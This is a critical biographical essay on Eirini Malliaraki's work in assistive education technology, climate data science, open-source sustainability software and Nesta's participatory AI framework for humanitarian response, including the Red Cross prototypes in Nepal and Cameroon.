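# Eirini Malliaraki: from design and innovation work to AI policy

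## Education, early design work and the 2018 reading list on AI ethics

Eirini Malliaraki is a design engineer, trained to combine engineering with product and service design. She was an early team member at Filisia, a London education technology company, and later worked on AI and climate at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for AI and data science. In 2018 she published a reading list on AI ethics, and she later co-wrote a paper for the innovation foundation Nesta on involving people affected by AI in building it. She has since moved into science ventures and research philanthropy.

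Most public information about her career comes from short biographies, and they don't all agree. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Eirini Malliaraki*, a staff profile, lists her latest post, R&D Translation Manager. The Design Council's *Eirini Malliaraki* is out of date and still lists her at Deep Science Ventures, a venture studio (a firm that creates companies itself instead of only investing in existing ones). The Org's *Eirini Malliaraki*, an entry in a third-party directory of company staff, is also out of date, but it is the only source for several of her job titles. She describes her career herself in Subak's *Fellow Spotlight*, an interview she gave while finishing a climate fellowship there. Gust, a site where startups look for investors, also has an undated profile of Filisia, *Filisia Interfaces Ltd*.

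| Organisation | Role | Dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filisia | Founder, or financing and operations officer | Company founded June 2014; her own dates not given | Renaissance Philanthropy for the first title, Gust for the second and the date |
| Morphological Computation Lab, Imperial College London | Researcher | Before Microsoft | Subak |
| Microsoft Research UK | Researcher | Before the Turing | Subak |
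| Alan Turing Institute | Project Development Manager | Two and a half years | The Org for the title, Subak for the length |
| Nesta | Systems architect and designer | Not given | The Org |
| Subak | Climate fellow | Overlapped with Deep Science Ventures | The Org, Subak |
| University College London, public policy department (STEaPP) | Senior Research Fellow | Not given | The Org |
| Innovate UK, a public funder of business innovation | Assessor | Not given | The Org |
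| Deep Science Ventures | Head of the Founder Community, later Head of Product | Not given | Subak, Renaissance Philanthropy |
| Renaissance Philanthropy | R&D Translation Manager | Latest known post | Renaissance Philanthropy |

According to the Design Council, Malliaraki has led projects on AI and collective intelligence "since 2019" at Imperial, the Turing, Microsoft and Nesta. (Collective intelligence is what groups can know or decide by pooling information, ideas and judgement, often with the help of technology.) That start date barely fits her own account in the Subak interview, where she put Imperial first, then Microsoft, then two and a half years at the Turing. She had already joined Deep Science Ventures by the time of the interview, which took place in about 2022, since she mentioned a $900 million purchase commitment by Stripe and Meta as the latest news in carbon removal. The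 Turing job therefore probably began no later than 2019, and at least some of the Imperial and Microsoft work came earlier.

### Education

Malliaraki studied Innovation Design Engineering, a postgraduate course that Imperial College London and the Royal College of Art run together. Renaissance Philanthropy lists her degree as a joint MA/MSc, which reflects the partnership between an engineering school and an art school. Imperial College London's *Algae air purifiers and printable pixels*, a report on one year's student exhibition, gives some idea of what the training leads to. Students from the course and its sister course, Global Innovation Design, showed more than fifty projects. The two in the headline are typical because they are working objects as much as research results.

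Her earlier education is less certain. The Org lists degrees from the Athens University of Economics and Business and the University of the Arts London, without subjects or years, and mentions a background in finance. None of the other biographies includes these degrees, though the finance background fits her job at Filisia, where, according to Gust, she handled financing and operations.

### Filisia

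Filisia makes devices and software for people with disabilities, especially children in special education. Its first product, Monoma, was a set of touch-sensitive controllers that light up in any colour and connect wirelessly to a program of games and musical exercises. A student presses a controller, gets an immediate response in light and sound, and plays a memory, storytelling or turn-taking game without spoken instructions. Georgios Papadakis, the chief executive, argued in Filisia's *IoT for Autism* (2016), the release that launched the product, that special education relies on repetition, so students get bored, and bored students need more of a therapist's time.

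Monoma also measured its users, and the data that went back to therapists included reaction times, memory, force and speed, according to the Tech4Good Awards, which made it a finalist for an accessibility prize in 2016. Filisia advertised machine learning that adapted to each student's needs, and a promotional post, HuffPost UK's *Communications That Include Us All*, described the aim as finding a student's comfort zone and pushing a little beyond it. Two years before her reading list, Malliaraki's company was therefore already selling software that assessed disabled children, at least partly by algorithm. It is hard to tell how much machine learning the early product contained. London Metropolitan University's *Filisia* describes a joint project to develop AI-powered analytics for the company's later system, Cosmo, which suggests that the original version was fairly modest.

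Renaissance Philanthropy and Subak both call Malliaraki the founder of Filisia. Gust lists Papadakis alone as founder and chief executive, and Malliaraki as one of five team members. Envolve Global's *filisia*, a page from a startup accelerator, names both among four applicants. Filisia's *New product launch* (2021) still lists Papadakis as chief executive. The simplest explanation is that Malliaraki was a co-founder who managed finances and operations while Papadakis ran the company, but no source says this explicitly.

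According to Gust, the early business had raised £100,000 through awards and £50,000 through a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. It had built ten generations of prototypes and worked with more than 70 therapists, three rehabilitation centres and 30 users and parents. It planned to sell devices outright to families and subscriptions to therapists and rehabilitation centres.

Its reach grew considerably after that, according to figures from the company or people connected with it. Filisia reported that more than 1,000 schools, therapy centres and homes in 30 countries used Cosmo. Renaissance Philanthropy puts the total at thousands of users in more than 35 countries. A retailer gave the highest count, over 3,500 organisations and more than 30,000 learners (Wild, 2024, *Cosmo by Filisia*). These figures are compatible if they describe different years, but they don't measure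 how well the product worked. Malliaraki called herself a "former entrepreneur" by the time of the Subak interview, so some of the growth probably came after she left.

The evidence that the product helps is weaker. Wild describes a five-week study with the University of Birmingham in which five autistic children with severe learning difficulties each had eight ten-minute sessions with Cosmo. Engagement rose or stayed high for four of the five, and most showed more positive emotion. The children also communicated more than the researchers would typically expect of such a group. These results are encouraging, but the study was very small and the summary mentions no comparison group, so the novelty of the device or the extra adult attention could account for part of the effect. One of the two researchers, Lila Kossyvaki, is also listed on Gust as Filisia's scientific adviser. A study like this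 can't support the company's 2021 claim, which it credited to researchers at Birmingham and Cambridge, that Cosmo "significantly improves" engagement and communication.

Cosmo has lasted as a product, and in November 2025 it won an inclusive technology award from Nasen, a UK charity for special educational needs, according to BESA's *Cosmo Wins Nasen's Inclusive Technology of the Year 2025 Award* (2025).

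### Imperial and Microsoft Research

At Imperial, Malliaraki shifted her focus from classrooms to ecosystems. The Morphological Computation Lab studies how a body's physical state can improve perception and action. According to Imperial College London, the group tests its ideas on soft robots it builds because overlapping motor signals are hard to separate in a living animal. Her own projects were more applied. She told Subak that she developed sensing devices to help rainforest communities in Chile and Brazil adapt to mass extinction, created workshops to teach students about river ecology, and worked on circular economy plans for agriculture, which turn waste back into something useful.

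The Design Council describes what seems to be the same work slightly differently. It says the devices were bio-loggers, small sensors that record an animal's movements or condition, and were meant to help threatened species. It says the agricultural work converted food waste into farming resources in Chilean deserts, and it also lists bio-inspired robotics for rainforests. The two accounts differ on whom the devices were for, though both can be true, since a device that tracks wildlife can also inform the people who live nearby. Neither account reports whether anyone went on using the devices.

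Even less is public about Malliaraki's time at Microsoft Research, which she described to Subak as a "stint" on human-AI interaction, the study of how people understand, use and correct AI systems. She named no project or result. The subject is close to her earlier work, since a therapist reading Monoma's charts also has to decide how far to trust a machine's assessment of a child.

### The 2018 reading list

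Malliaraki's first known contribution to the debate about AI and society was a collection of other people's work for engineers, designers and policy makers. She posted "Toward ethical, transparent and fair AI/ML: a critical reading list" on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents, on 19 February 2018. The list was last changed in January 2019, according to its entry in Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of such projects. It therefore covers the debate before chatbots built on large language models reached the public.

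The title implies a position of sorts. Addressing one list to engineers, designers and policy makers makes much more sense if ethical problems in AI cross the boundaries between their jobs than if engineers can fix them alone in the code. Transparency concerns whether people can find out how a system reached its result, and fairness concerns who is harmed when it errs. When a model scores loan applications, an engineer can change how often it wrongly rejects people from a particular group. A designer decides what rejected applicants see on the screen and whether they can challenge the decision, but only a policy maker can oblige the bank to hear the challenge.

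awesome.facts.dev's *criticalML*, another directory entry, describes the list's subject as the "sociotechnical implications" of AI and machine learning, and adds scientists and the general public to its readers. A sociotechnical system is a technology considered together with the people, institutions and rules around it. On this view, the thing to examine in the loan example is the whole arrangement: the model, the past lending decisions in its training data, the staff who act on the score, and the law on appeals. An accurate model can still do harm in that arrangement if nobody is able to correct its mistakes. The approach has a cost too. Once everything around the model counts as part of the system, it gets harder to say what a particular engineer should do differently on Monday morning.

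The list found a modest audience. Ecosyste.ms recorded 367 stars, which are roughly like bookmarks, and 28 forks, which are copies other users make to adapt or build on a project. At least one later compilation, a data ethics reader on GitHub (2019), includes Malliaraki's list alongside books such as Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*. The reader uses a broad definition of ethics that covers racial and economic equity as well as democratic and human rights, and it is meant to influence how organisations build data systems into their business. Its compiler also chose a 1993 article by Frank Fischer on citizen participation in policy expertise, a theme close to Malliaraki's later work at Nesta.

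The compiler of the reading list wrote that inclusion is "not an endorsement of all viewpoints" in the readings, only a judgement that they deserve serious consideration. The same caution applies to any reading list, since someone may include a paper because they agree with it, because they think it wrong but influential, or because they want beginners to know the dispute exists. An argument, by contrast, commits its author to a conclusion and the reasons for it, so a critic can show that a reason fails. Stars and forks are also little guide to what people think of the readings, since people bookmark plenty of things they never read.

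The list is decent evidence of what Malliaraki thought engineers, designers and policy makers should be discussing in 2018, but poor evidence of her own positions. For example, we can't tell from it whether she would have accepted a less accurate model for one that people could understand. Her choice of readers is probably the most revealing part, because it was entirely her own. She included policy makers in the title when all her known jobs had been in design, research and running a company.

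## Climate work at the Alan Turing Institute and the survey of open-source environmental software

The Alan Turing Institute opened in 2015 and is headquartered at the British Library in London. It works with universities, companies, charities and government. Malliaraki told Subak that she helped build a programme there on AI for climate action, and that her work ranged from data policy to setting up academic projects on environmental monitoring. As a project development manager, she probably worked more on getting research started than on doing it herself.

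She also helped scope a collaboration with Microsoft AI for Earth, the company's environmental programme, and Pangeo, a set of open-source tools for analysing very large geoscience datasets. Decades of satellite or climate-model data can be too big for a researcher's own computer, so Pangeo combines Python software to run the analysis on cloud servers or supercomputers. Malliaraki thought of it as a "horizontal enabler", one set of tools that could support many climate projects. She didn't tell Subak what came of the collaboration.

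### The Turing's environmental programme

*Tackling climate change with data science and AI*, a 2023 white paper by Conner, Hosking and colleagues, reviews the environmental side of AI for Science and Government, a publicly funded five-year, £38.8 million programme that began in 2018. According to the paper, the programme's climate work began in 2019 and its dedicated environment theme in 2021. Those dates fit Malliaraki's time at the institute, so the programme she described is probably this one or an early form of it. However, she isn't one of the paper's six authors, and she didn't mention any of its featured projects to Subak.

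One of those projects classified plankton for Cefas, a government marine science centre. An instrument on its research ship photographed seawater faster than staff could go through the pictures, about 80% of which showed debris. In December 2021 a two-week hackathon produced software that classifies 50 organisms a second with over 90% accuracy, and Cefas was using it on the ship within six months. Another project, IceNet, used satellite observations and climate simulations to learn to forecast Arctic sea ice six months ahead. Conner and colleagues report that it was more accurate than the best physics-based systems and ran 2,000 times faster on a laptop than those systems did on a supercomputer.

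The other two featured projects dealt with the effects of a warmer climate on people. Researchers simulated how extreme heat affects individuals of different ages and health, since a regional average can conceal the risk to the most vulnerable people. They also built a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy, of an underground farm to help run it more efficiently. The institute chose to publicise these successes, so the featured projects probably look better than the programme's typical project.

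The plankton team saved time by using Scivision, an open-source catalogue of image datasets and trained computer vision models. The Alan Turing Institute said in a longer report on the programme that Scivision was meant to limit duplicated development work. For example, a researcher who wants to find trees in satellite images can first try models that others have trained. Malliaraki liked Pangeo for much the same reason.

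The Turing still does environmental research in 2026, but under pressure to put defence and security first. Horton (2025), in *New Turing Programme Aims to Harness AI for National Priorities*, reported that a strategic reset kept environment and sustainability as one of three areas, alongside defence and health. UKRI, the institute's public funder, then called its value for money "not yet satisfactory" in *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* and recommended a single mission built around national resilience, security and defence. Environmental forecasting fits fairly easily under resilience, and it was still in the institute's portfolio in October, according to its job advert *Distinguished Scientist, AI for Physical Systems*. On 30 November, Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a review had found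 "positive progress" on costs and benefits to taxpayers.

### From Pangeo to the Subak fellowship

Malliaraki told Subak that the Pangeo work showed her how much environmental researchers struggle with basic infrastructure. They needed better ways to catalogue data, find it and trace its origins, and the communities that wrote the underlying software needed support. The National Lottery Community Fund, which gives lottery money to community projects in the UK, then commissioned her to find out what digital infrastructure communities need for climate action. The commission focused on very local uses, such as how open data could help a neighbourhood cut its emissions or prepare for climate change. She applied for the Subak fellowship a few months later.

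Her fellowship project was to map the open digital infrastructure for climate action, meaning the openly licensed software, data and standards on which many other projects depend. She compared it to an ecosystem with keystone species, whose loss would affect everything around them. A small software package can be just as important. If dozens of energy models use a package and its only developer gets a new job, all of those models are affected, but a funder looking for big or famous projects would never notice the package.

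### How the survey worked

Tobias Augspurger, an aerospace engineer who calibrates satellite instruments, started a list of open-source environmental projects with a friend during the pandemic, as part of a small community called Protontypes. In a talk presenting the results, available on TIB AV-Portal as *Open Source in Environmental Sustainability*, he recalled that Malliaraki joined early on, after doing something similar about four years before, and that Subak funded her. Josh Hopkins of Open Corridor, who wanted to combine several of the listed projects in a larger piece of software, joined later. The three published "Open Source in Environmental Sustainability" in early 2023.

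Augspurger spent more than 500 hours on the list, with help from over 30 volunteers. *The Open Source Sustainability Ecosystem* (Augspurger, Malliaraki and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the study, describes how they compiled it between October 2020 and August 2022. They searched code-sharing sites by keyword, mined scientific papers for references to code, and looked at what developers in the field had bookmarked. To be included, a project needed an open licence, a clear environmental purpose, enough documentation for reuse, and users outside its own team.

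Scripts then collected metadata from GitHub, including each project's age, licence, programming language, contributors and commits (saved changes to the code). The authors labelled each organisation's type and country by hand. They also interviewed 15 developers and contributors in fields from batteries to climate science. They asked how each project was funded, how many users it had, what data it lacked and which other fields the developers would like to work with.

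The authors also invented the Development Distribution Score, which measures how much a project depends on one person. It is one minus the top contributor's share of all commits, so if one programmer made 70 of 100 commits, the score is 0.3. The score gets closer to 1 as the work spreads across more people. Commits are a rough measure of work, since one might fix a typo and another might add a year's work. The authors acknowledge that the score also leaves out everyone who helps without writing code.

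### What the survey found

The list contained 1,339 projects, 1,187 of them on GitHub. About 995 of those were active, meaning they had at least one commit or closed issue (a resolved bug report or request) in the previous year. Nearly all the statistics describe these active GitHub projects. The median project was four and a half years old and had six contributors, and a single programmer had made about 70% of its commits.

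Around 45% of the projects dealt with living ecosystems, water, energy system modelling, transport or buildings. Augspurger and colleagues attribute this to mature research, many scientific organisations and plenty of open data. Solar and wind power were also well served. Only 11 projects dealt with sustainable investment and 22 with observing and modelling emissions. Batteries, hydrogen, bioenergy and carbon capture had few projects, and carbon offsets had too few to study in depth.

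Malliaraki had expected some of this. While the research was still under way, she told Subak that sustainable finance was "notoriously opaque", and blamed greenwashing and a lack of incentives to share. Augspurger made a similar argument in his talk. He said rating agencies often disagree about how sustainable a company is, so the company can pick the one that rates it favourably, and that outsiders can't check how the agencies reached their scores.

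The counts are useful for finding fields that might need help, but they don't measure how much help each one needs, because one excellent battery model might be worth more than ten mediocre ones. The ranking also depends on how the authors divided the topics. Augspurger admitted that ecosystems ranked first partly because he and the others had split climate science into several topics, which would have taken first place if combined.

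The organisations behind the projects were quite mixed, and Augspurger and colleagues saw a different risk in each type.

| Type of organisation | Share | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Community-driven, with no institution behind it | 25.8% | Uncertain funding |
| Academic | 23.4% | High staff turnover and little practical use |
| Government agency | 15.9% | Political change |
| For-profit | 14.3% | A change in company strategy |
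| Non-profit | 10.8% | Too few resources to sustain the work |
| Collaboration between several bodies | 9.7% | Slow development without clear leadership |

### Recommendations to funders

The recommendations on maintenance have the best support. Augspurger and colleagues found that non-profits and think tanks could raise money for a new project fairly easily, but that raising money to maintain one was almost impossible. University software engineers fitted maintenance in between research projects. Fewer than 4% of projects invited donations through GitHub, and some widely used packages, such as the weather data tool Meteostat, depended heavily on one developer's goodwill. The authors therefore recommend dedicated funds for core development and maintenance, including documentation, technical standards and replacing old code.

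They also want funders of sustainable technology to apply an "open source first" criterion, and governments to make publicly funded research on sustainability open by default. They argue that philanthropists should count contributions to shared software as a result worth paying for. They propose an incubator that would combine existing tools into useful products and find users for them, such as cities and nature reserves. The evidence for the incubator is weaker, because the survey suggests that few such programmes exist, which isn't much reason to think a new one would succeed.

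Augspurger and colleagues name Subak among the funders who already work in the right way. Subak had paid for Malliaraki's part of the research, so it isn't a neutral example.

### LF Energy's version and later updates

The three authors first published the study themselves as an interactive website. In August 2023 LF Energy, the part of the Linux Foundation that supports open-source energy software, republished it as a PDF, "The Open Source Sustainability Ecosystem". Augspurger had already given the total of 1,339 projects in his talk, so the PDF was a new edition that used the existing count. Its main recommendations also match those of the first edition, as reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Open Source in Environmental Sustainability*.

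Both versions credit Malliaraki. The PDF lists her as the second of four authors, after Augspurger and before Hopkins and Dan Brown. Brown wasn't an author of the original. LF Energy (2023) also quoted her in its press release as head of Programme at Deep Science Ventures. The release wrongly describes all 1,339 projects as active.

Her share of the work on the study is harder to determine. Ecosyste.ms' *Open Source in Environmental Sustainability* counts 601 commits to the study's own repository: 424 by Augspurger, 116 by Hopkins, 60 by Malliaraki and one by a volunteer. That gives the study a distribution score of 0.295, almost exactly the median for the projects it surveyed. But commit counts are a poor measure of work on interviews or research design. Malliaraki described both to Subak in some detail, including how she worked out the methodology with Subak's team, so she may have done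 more of the study than her 10% of the commits suggests.

The authors automated most of the data collection so that anyone could repeat the survey. It doesn't seem to have had a second edition, and Ecosyste.ms shows no new work on the repository for more than two years. The numbers therefore describe the field in about 2022.

### The case for openness

Malliaraki gave Subak three main reasons to want climate software to be open, starting with public trust. If a government bases its climate pledge on an open model of the energy system, a critic can change an assumption, such as the future price of batteries, and see whether the model still supports the pledge. Augspurger gave a similar example in his talk, of two people with rival charts about the future of hydrogen who can't settle anything until both show their models. This seems right, and people can already check models this way in energy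 modelling, where open tools are common.

She sometimes overstated the case for open source. In LF Energy's press release, she called it "the only way" to reliably understand an organisation's environmental impact. But a company can enter false figures into open-source software, and an auditor with confidential access can check a program even without public code. The study addresses part of this objection by recommending satellite measurements of emissions, which don't rely on what companies report.

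Malliaraki also told Subak that openness is a key indicator of sustainable development, because people with genuinely sustainable intentions would want others to check and improve their work. The study itself contains good reasons to doubt this. Some companies wanted to keep models of their batteries closed for several years because they feared competitors would use them for free. That is an ordinary commercial motive, and it is weak evidence of how much they care about the environment. Open tools can also have harmful uses. Augspurger and colleagues point out that the same geoscience software might help someone find geothermal energy or exploit an oil field.

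She argues that climate technology needs local adaptation because the Global North develops most of it, while the Global South urgently needs it and has different conditions. An open licence allows engineers to adapt a model to their own electricity grid without asking the original developer. She saw this as a matter of climate justice, because it could reduce the power that some countries have over others. An open licence doesn't seem to be enough, though. *7 interesting metrics about open source in sustainability* (Augspurger and Hopkins, 2023) placed 64% of projects in Europe and North America. Asia had only 1.9% of the organisations, despite having more GitHub users than Europe.

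The way the authors compiled their list could exaggerate that gap. They left GitLab and other platforms out of the statistics, and volunteers are more likely to know about projects in their own countries and languages. Augspurger said he had searched hard for Asian organisations, so the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The figures describe who writes the software, and the authors had very little data on who uses it. If planners in Kenya rely on a German energy model, that would support Malliaraki's argument, but the survey would not show it.

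Her last argument was that openness reduces duplicated work, which matters because emissions have to fall quickly. She liked the saying that "open source means a problem has to be solved once." But Augspurger and colleagues found that most of the projects were used in isolation and rarely connected to each other. Malliaraki had noticed this too, and told Subak that people who assess methane capture on farms and people who calculate the lifetime emissions of products used different tools and didn't communicate at all. Open code saves effort only if other people can find it, trust that someone maintains it, and use it with their own data. Her evidence therefore supports paying for directories, common standards and maintenance more than openness alone.

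The survey is weaker evidence for the benefits of openness in general. It concludes that the field embodies four principles, including transparency and local adaptation, but a project had to follow at least one of them to be listed. It also left out inactive projects, which Augspurger's impression was made up more than 90% of those he came across. Abandoned tools are open too, but they probably don't save anyone much work. A better test would compare open and closed tools in the same field, for example by checking whether errors in open energy models get corrected sooner than errors in closed ones.

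## Nesta and the framework for participatory AI in humanitarian work

At Nesta, Malliaraki worked on how people affected by an AI system could help build it. Nesta launched its Centre for Collective Intelligence Design in September 2018 to combine human and machine intelligence in tackling social problems, according to Bromford Lab's *Nesta launch The Centre for Collective Intelligence Design*.

Her exact role there is unclear, since the Design Council doesn't name the projects she led. The Org also lists UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, among her past organisations without giving a role or dates.

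Her publications are better evidence. In September 2021, Nesta published *Participatory AI for humanitarian innovation*, a briefing paper she wrote with Aleks Berditchevskaia, a researcher at the centre, and Kathy Peach, its director. The paper draws on an evidence review by Imre Bard and doesn't identify who contributed which ideas. She also co-wrote a companion report, *Collective crisis intelligence for frontline humanitarian response*, with five others (Berditchevskaia, Peach and colleagues, 2021).

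### Promises of participation and distant AI

In 2016 the members of the Grand Bargain, an agreement to reform humanitarian aid, promised a "participation revolution" that would give people in crises more say. Progress was slow. Berditchevskaia, Peach and Malliaraki report that more than a third of the signatories had missed a target for local funding by the end of 2020. They also cite research by Elrha, a humanitarian innovation body, that found only 33% of innovation projects had consulted members of affected communities while developing their product.

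Aid agencies were adopting AI that others had built far away. Peach and Berditchevskaia (2022) reported in *Local communities should be part of designing humanitarian AI* that even among tools trained on local data or insights, fewer than a third were meant for local organisations or affected people. Developers thousands of miles away can easily choose the wrong problem or miss useful data, and a model that works in one place often fails in another.

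The briefing paper proposes participatory AI, which involves people other than the developers, such as users and those affected, in creating an AI system. Nesta wanted to use it to build tools for what it calls collective crisis intelligence, which combines information from crisis-affected communities and frontline responders with AI. Nesta's *Introducing collective crisis intelligence* gives the example of Sentry Syria, which combined acoustic sensors, volunteers' reports and online media to detect warplanes, and warned civilians five to ten minutes before a strike.

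Collective crisis intelligence concerns where a tool's information comes from, while participatory AI concerns who helps to make the tool. If a company scraped flood victims' social media posts and trained a model on them without consulting the victims, the project would fit Nesta's definition of collective crisis intelligence, but it wouldn't be participatory.

### Four levels of participation

The authors adapted four levels of participation from citizen science and similar fields.

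| Level | How people take part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | They give their views outside the development process, with no guarantee of any effect | UNHCR staff interviewed displaced Somalis before building a model to predict refugee arrivals |
| Contribution | They do one task the developers need, usually for a limited time | Emergency volunteers corrected an AI system's labels on photos of hurricane damage |
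| Collaboration | They take part at several points and can shape the model | Donors, recipients, volunteers and staff helped design an algorithm for sharing out surplus food |
| Co-creation | They help to start and oversee the project, and work on it throughout | Wikipedia's language communities request, audit and can withdraw content moderation models |

A higher level of participation doesn't always mean more influence. The UNHCR interviews count only as consultation, but the developers learned from them that local goat prices were related to displacement, and made those prices one of the model's main inputs.

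The examples also apply the definitions loosely. Berditchevskaia, Peach and Malliaraki describe the hurricane volunteers as local responders, but the volunteers belonged to an emergency team from Montgomery County, in the United States, and the system was assessing damage in the Bahamas. They knew a lot about disasters, but they weren't the people who had lost their homes in the storm.

People can participate in an AI project at four stages: choosing the problem, collecting data, developing the algorithm, and overseeing it after deployment. Clinicians took part in all four stages of Sepsis Watch, a hospital tool that predicts which patients will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Frontline doctors proposed the project and defined the problem. Clinical experts selected the data and the measurements for the model. Once the engineers had a working version, clinicians checked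 it against known cases, and nurses helped review the screens they would use. A small group of nurses tried the tool for a month before the wider launch, and their feedback changed how it fitted into their work. A committee of nursing, medical and technical leaders met every month during the pilot to address staff concerns.

Sepsis Watch took two and a half years. The hospital's doctors and nurses had a good deal of control, but the list of participants includes no patients. This was typical of the projects covered. The review found "almost no examples" in which people directly affected by an AI system were co-creators at any stage of model development. Co-creation usually meant developers worked with the professionals who would use the tool.

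The paper has good examples of nurses and aid workers improving software, but very little evidence about what happens when patients or aid recipients do it. This is probably its most important finding, and it limits the claims that can be made for the framework.

### The land-use model in Zimbabwe

The case study that comes closest to filling this gap is from Mazvihwa, a farming area in Zimbabwe where people were turning woodland used for grazing into cropland. Most people understood the problem and local leaders wanted to act, but coordinating everyone was hard. The Muonde Trust, a community research organisation, decided to work with researchers from abroad to build a model of local land use. One of the trust's co-founders had developed the idea with other students at an academic summer school.

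They chose an agent-based model, a simulation in which many individual actors follow set rules and users can watch the combined effect. Muonde supplied three decades of its own data and advised the outside researchers on what the model had to include. After the researchers built a first version, the two groups adjusted it together in workshops, which helped keep enough detail for local people to recognise the place.

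Muonde's staff then took the finished model to the chief, the ward head and the village heads. They used it to show what different decisions would do to the land, and the discussions led to a policy change that let people farm fallow fields again. Over the next two years, people established 41 new homesteads on formerly fallow land. Residents said the model had helped them see how their choices affected each other.

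This is a good result, though the case study has no comparison with a similar area, so the policy might have changed anyway. The project also took five years and depended on a partner with a 35-year research programme, which most villages don't have.

Even here, the wider community had a smaller part than Muonde's staff. Berditchevskaia, Peach and Malliaraki call the staff's role co-creation, but they classify the villagers' role as collaboration in one place and contribution in another. An agent-based model is also quite different from the machine learning that aid agencies mostly use, since a village head can question a rule about where cattle graze much more easily than the weights in a neural network.

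### Five design questions and the risks to aid

The authors give practitioners five questions to answer about any participatory project:

1. Who defines the process and what counts as success? If only the developers do, participation can become extractive or just a performance.
2. Whose participation is required? Projects work better when people can choose to join, but organisers must also look for those who are missing, such as women, disabled people and ethnic minorities.
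3. What is the intent behind participation? A short labelling task may be enough to improve accuracy, while trust and ownership need longer involvement.
4. How will participants be rewarded? They might want money, new skills or recognition, and taking part has costs for them.
5. What is the process for closing the project? Participants should hear what came of their work, and somebody has to decide what happens to their data.

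The first question matters most, because whoever defines success can answer the other four to suit themselves.

The paper also compares the risks of AI with the Core Humanitarian Standard, a set of commitments that aid organisations make to people in crises. One commitment is that aid should be relevant to people's needs. Developers who don't know the context may choose the wrong data or give the wrong factors too much weight, which makes the model's predictions worse. Another is that people should get aid when they need it. Good data is scarce in poor countries, so developers tend to use whatever is available, such as social media posts. This can leave out people who don't post.

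The standard also commits agencies to avoid doing harm. A model trained on past decisions can repeat past discrimination, which is especially serious for people fleeing persecution. The authors suggest that communities could help collect missing data and agree on what a fair result would be. They don't think participation is enough by itself, and also call for sector-wide regulation and better data protection.

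### The Nepal prototype

Nesta tested the framework with the Red Cross in Nepal and Cameroon, with funding from the UK Humanitarian Innovation Hub. In July 2022 Nesta published the final report, *Localising AI for crisis response*, by Berditchevskaia, Peach and Isabel Stewart. Malliaraki did not co-write it and is not on its list of the project team, though the report cites both of her 2021 publications. Elrha's *Collective Crisis Intelligence for Frontline Responders* lists her among the people involved in the project. She therefore probably worked more on the research phase, which ended in September 2021, than on the prototypes.

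NFRI-Predict, the Nepal tool, predicts which non-food relief items, such as blankets, buckets and saris, a household will need after a flood. Communities had complained that the Red Cross's standard packages didn't always meet their needs. Volunteers asked more than 3,000 households in two districts which of 22 items they considered essential. The team used the answers to train a logistic regression model, a fairly simple statistical method that people can inspect. Red Cross staff enter a household's location, size, building material and other details, and the tool estimates how likely each item is to be essential.

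Red Cross staff, officials and residents helped choose the model's inputs in workshops. Their preference for leaving out ethnicity clearly changed the system, and Berditchevskaia, Peach and Stewart report that the model was just as accurate without that input. However, an audit found that the model was worse at predicting the clothing preferences of two ethnic groups. Berditchevskaia, Peach and Stewart don't connect the two results, but removing ethnicity could make such a gap harder to close, since people from different groups may want different clothes.

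In testing, the model scored 0.91 for hygiene items and 0.86 for shelter and clothing. These are F1 scores, which combine how many of the "essential" predictions were right with how many of the essential items the model found. A perfect score is 1. High scores were easy to get because most households had called most items essential. If they had chosen 80% of the items, a program that labelled everything essential would score 0.89 without using any information about the households.

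The team found that the model was poor at recognising inessential items. They considered this a relatively harmless error because the Red Cross already treats every item in its packages as essential. That is fair as far as safety goes, but this weakness also means the tool may not improve much on the existing packages, particularly when supplies are short and staff need to know what to leave out.

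Red Cross staff were more positive. In Kathmandu, 22 of them worked in eight groups to compare the tool with the current process in imagined scenarios. Six groups thought the tool would match people's needs better, and five thought it would make distribution faster. Staff in Mustang, a mountain district outside the survey, also rated it above the current process, but they would use it only if the team retrained it on data from their district. The 2021 paper makes the same point about local context.

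### The Cameroon prototype

Report and Respond was for Red Cross volunteers who heard rumours about COVID-19 during their work. A volunteer could text a rumour in French and get guidance on how to answer it. One algorithm matched the message to one of eight known types of rumour, and another grouped unfamiliar rumours so that staff could spot new ones.

The matching algorithm scored 0.86 on test data from Cameroon. The team then asked five Red Cross staff to write new rumours in more natural language, and the score fell to 0.75. Some of these rumours belonged to several categories, which the model handled badly. Berditchevskaia, Peach and Stewart present finding this weakness as a benefit of participation, and it seems to be one, because the original test data had not revealed it. They left the fix for future work.

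Another exercise went badly. Staff had successfully checked the labels on 530 comments, so the team gave 11 volunteers a simpler version to do on their phones. When the researchers inspected 50 of the volunteers' results, 40 were wrong. The volunteers had only a short briefing, and they may have been bored, frustrated by technical problems or unsure what the task was for. Participation can make data worse if organisers don't give people enough support.

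The volunteers still liked the tool, and all six groups in the evaluation expected faster responses. Five of the six trusted it at least as much as the existing paper system, although the report's summary says that most people in both countries trusted the tools *more*. All 24 volunteers agreed that people should trust computers to help them understand community feedback, including some who didn't fully understand how this tool worked.

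That last result is a little worrying, because workshops could easily increase trust in a system without making it more trustworthy. Magana Arango and Shilton distinguish between trust and trustworthiness in *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, a review of 95 participatory AI projects.

Neither prototype was ready for real use when the project ended, and the Cameroon Red Cross had no permanent staff who could develop AI models. The ratings in both countries were based on imagined use, so they don't show whether anyone would have received better aid. On the 2021 paper's scale, both projects reached collaboration, one level below co-creation. Residents joined the workshops in Nepal, but the participants in Cameroon were all Red Cross staff or volunteers.

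The framework has since entered the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The entry, *Participatory AI Framework*, carries a notice that the OECD doesn't vet or endorse the tools. It describes Nesta's own project but lists no use cases from anyone else.

### Objections and later evidence

Participation is slow and expensive, and emergencies leave little time for it. Sepsis Watch and the Zimbabwe model took years, although Wikipedia's communities needed only months for each of their models. Nesta acknowledges that people in a crisis may also be hard to reach or too distressed to take part. According to the 2021 paper, though, a project can involve people at just one or two points. This works reasonably well for floods, since volunteers can survey households before the water rises, but it helps less in a sudden war. Participatory AI also still "costs time and money", as guidance on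 ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service, warns.

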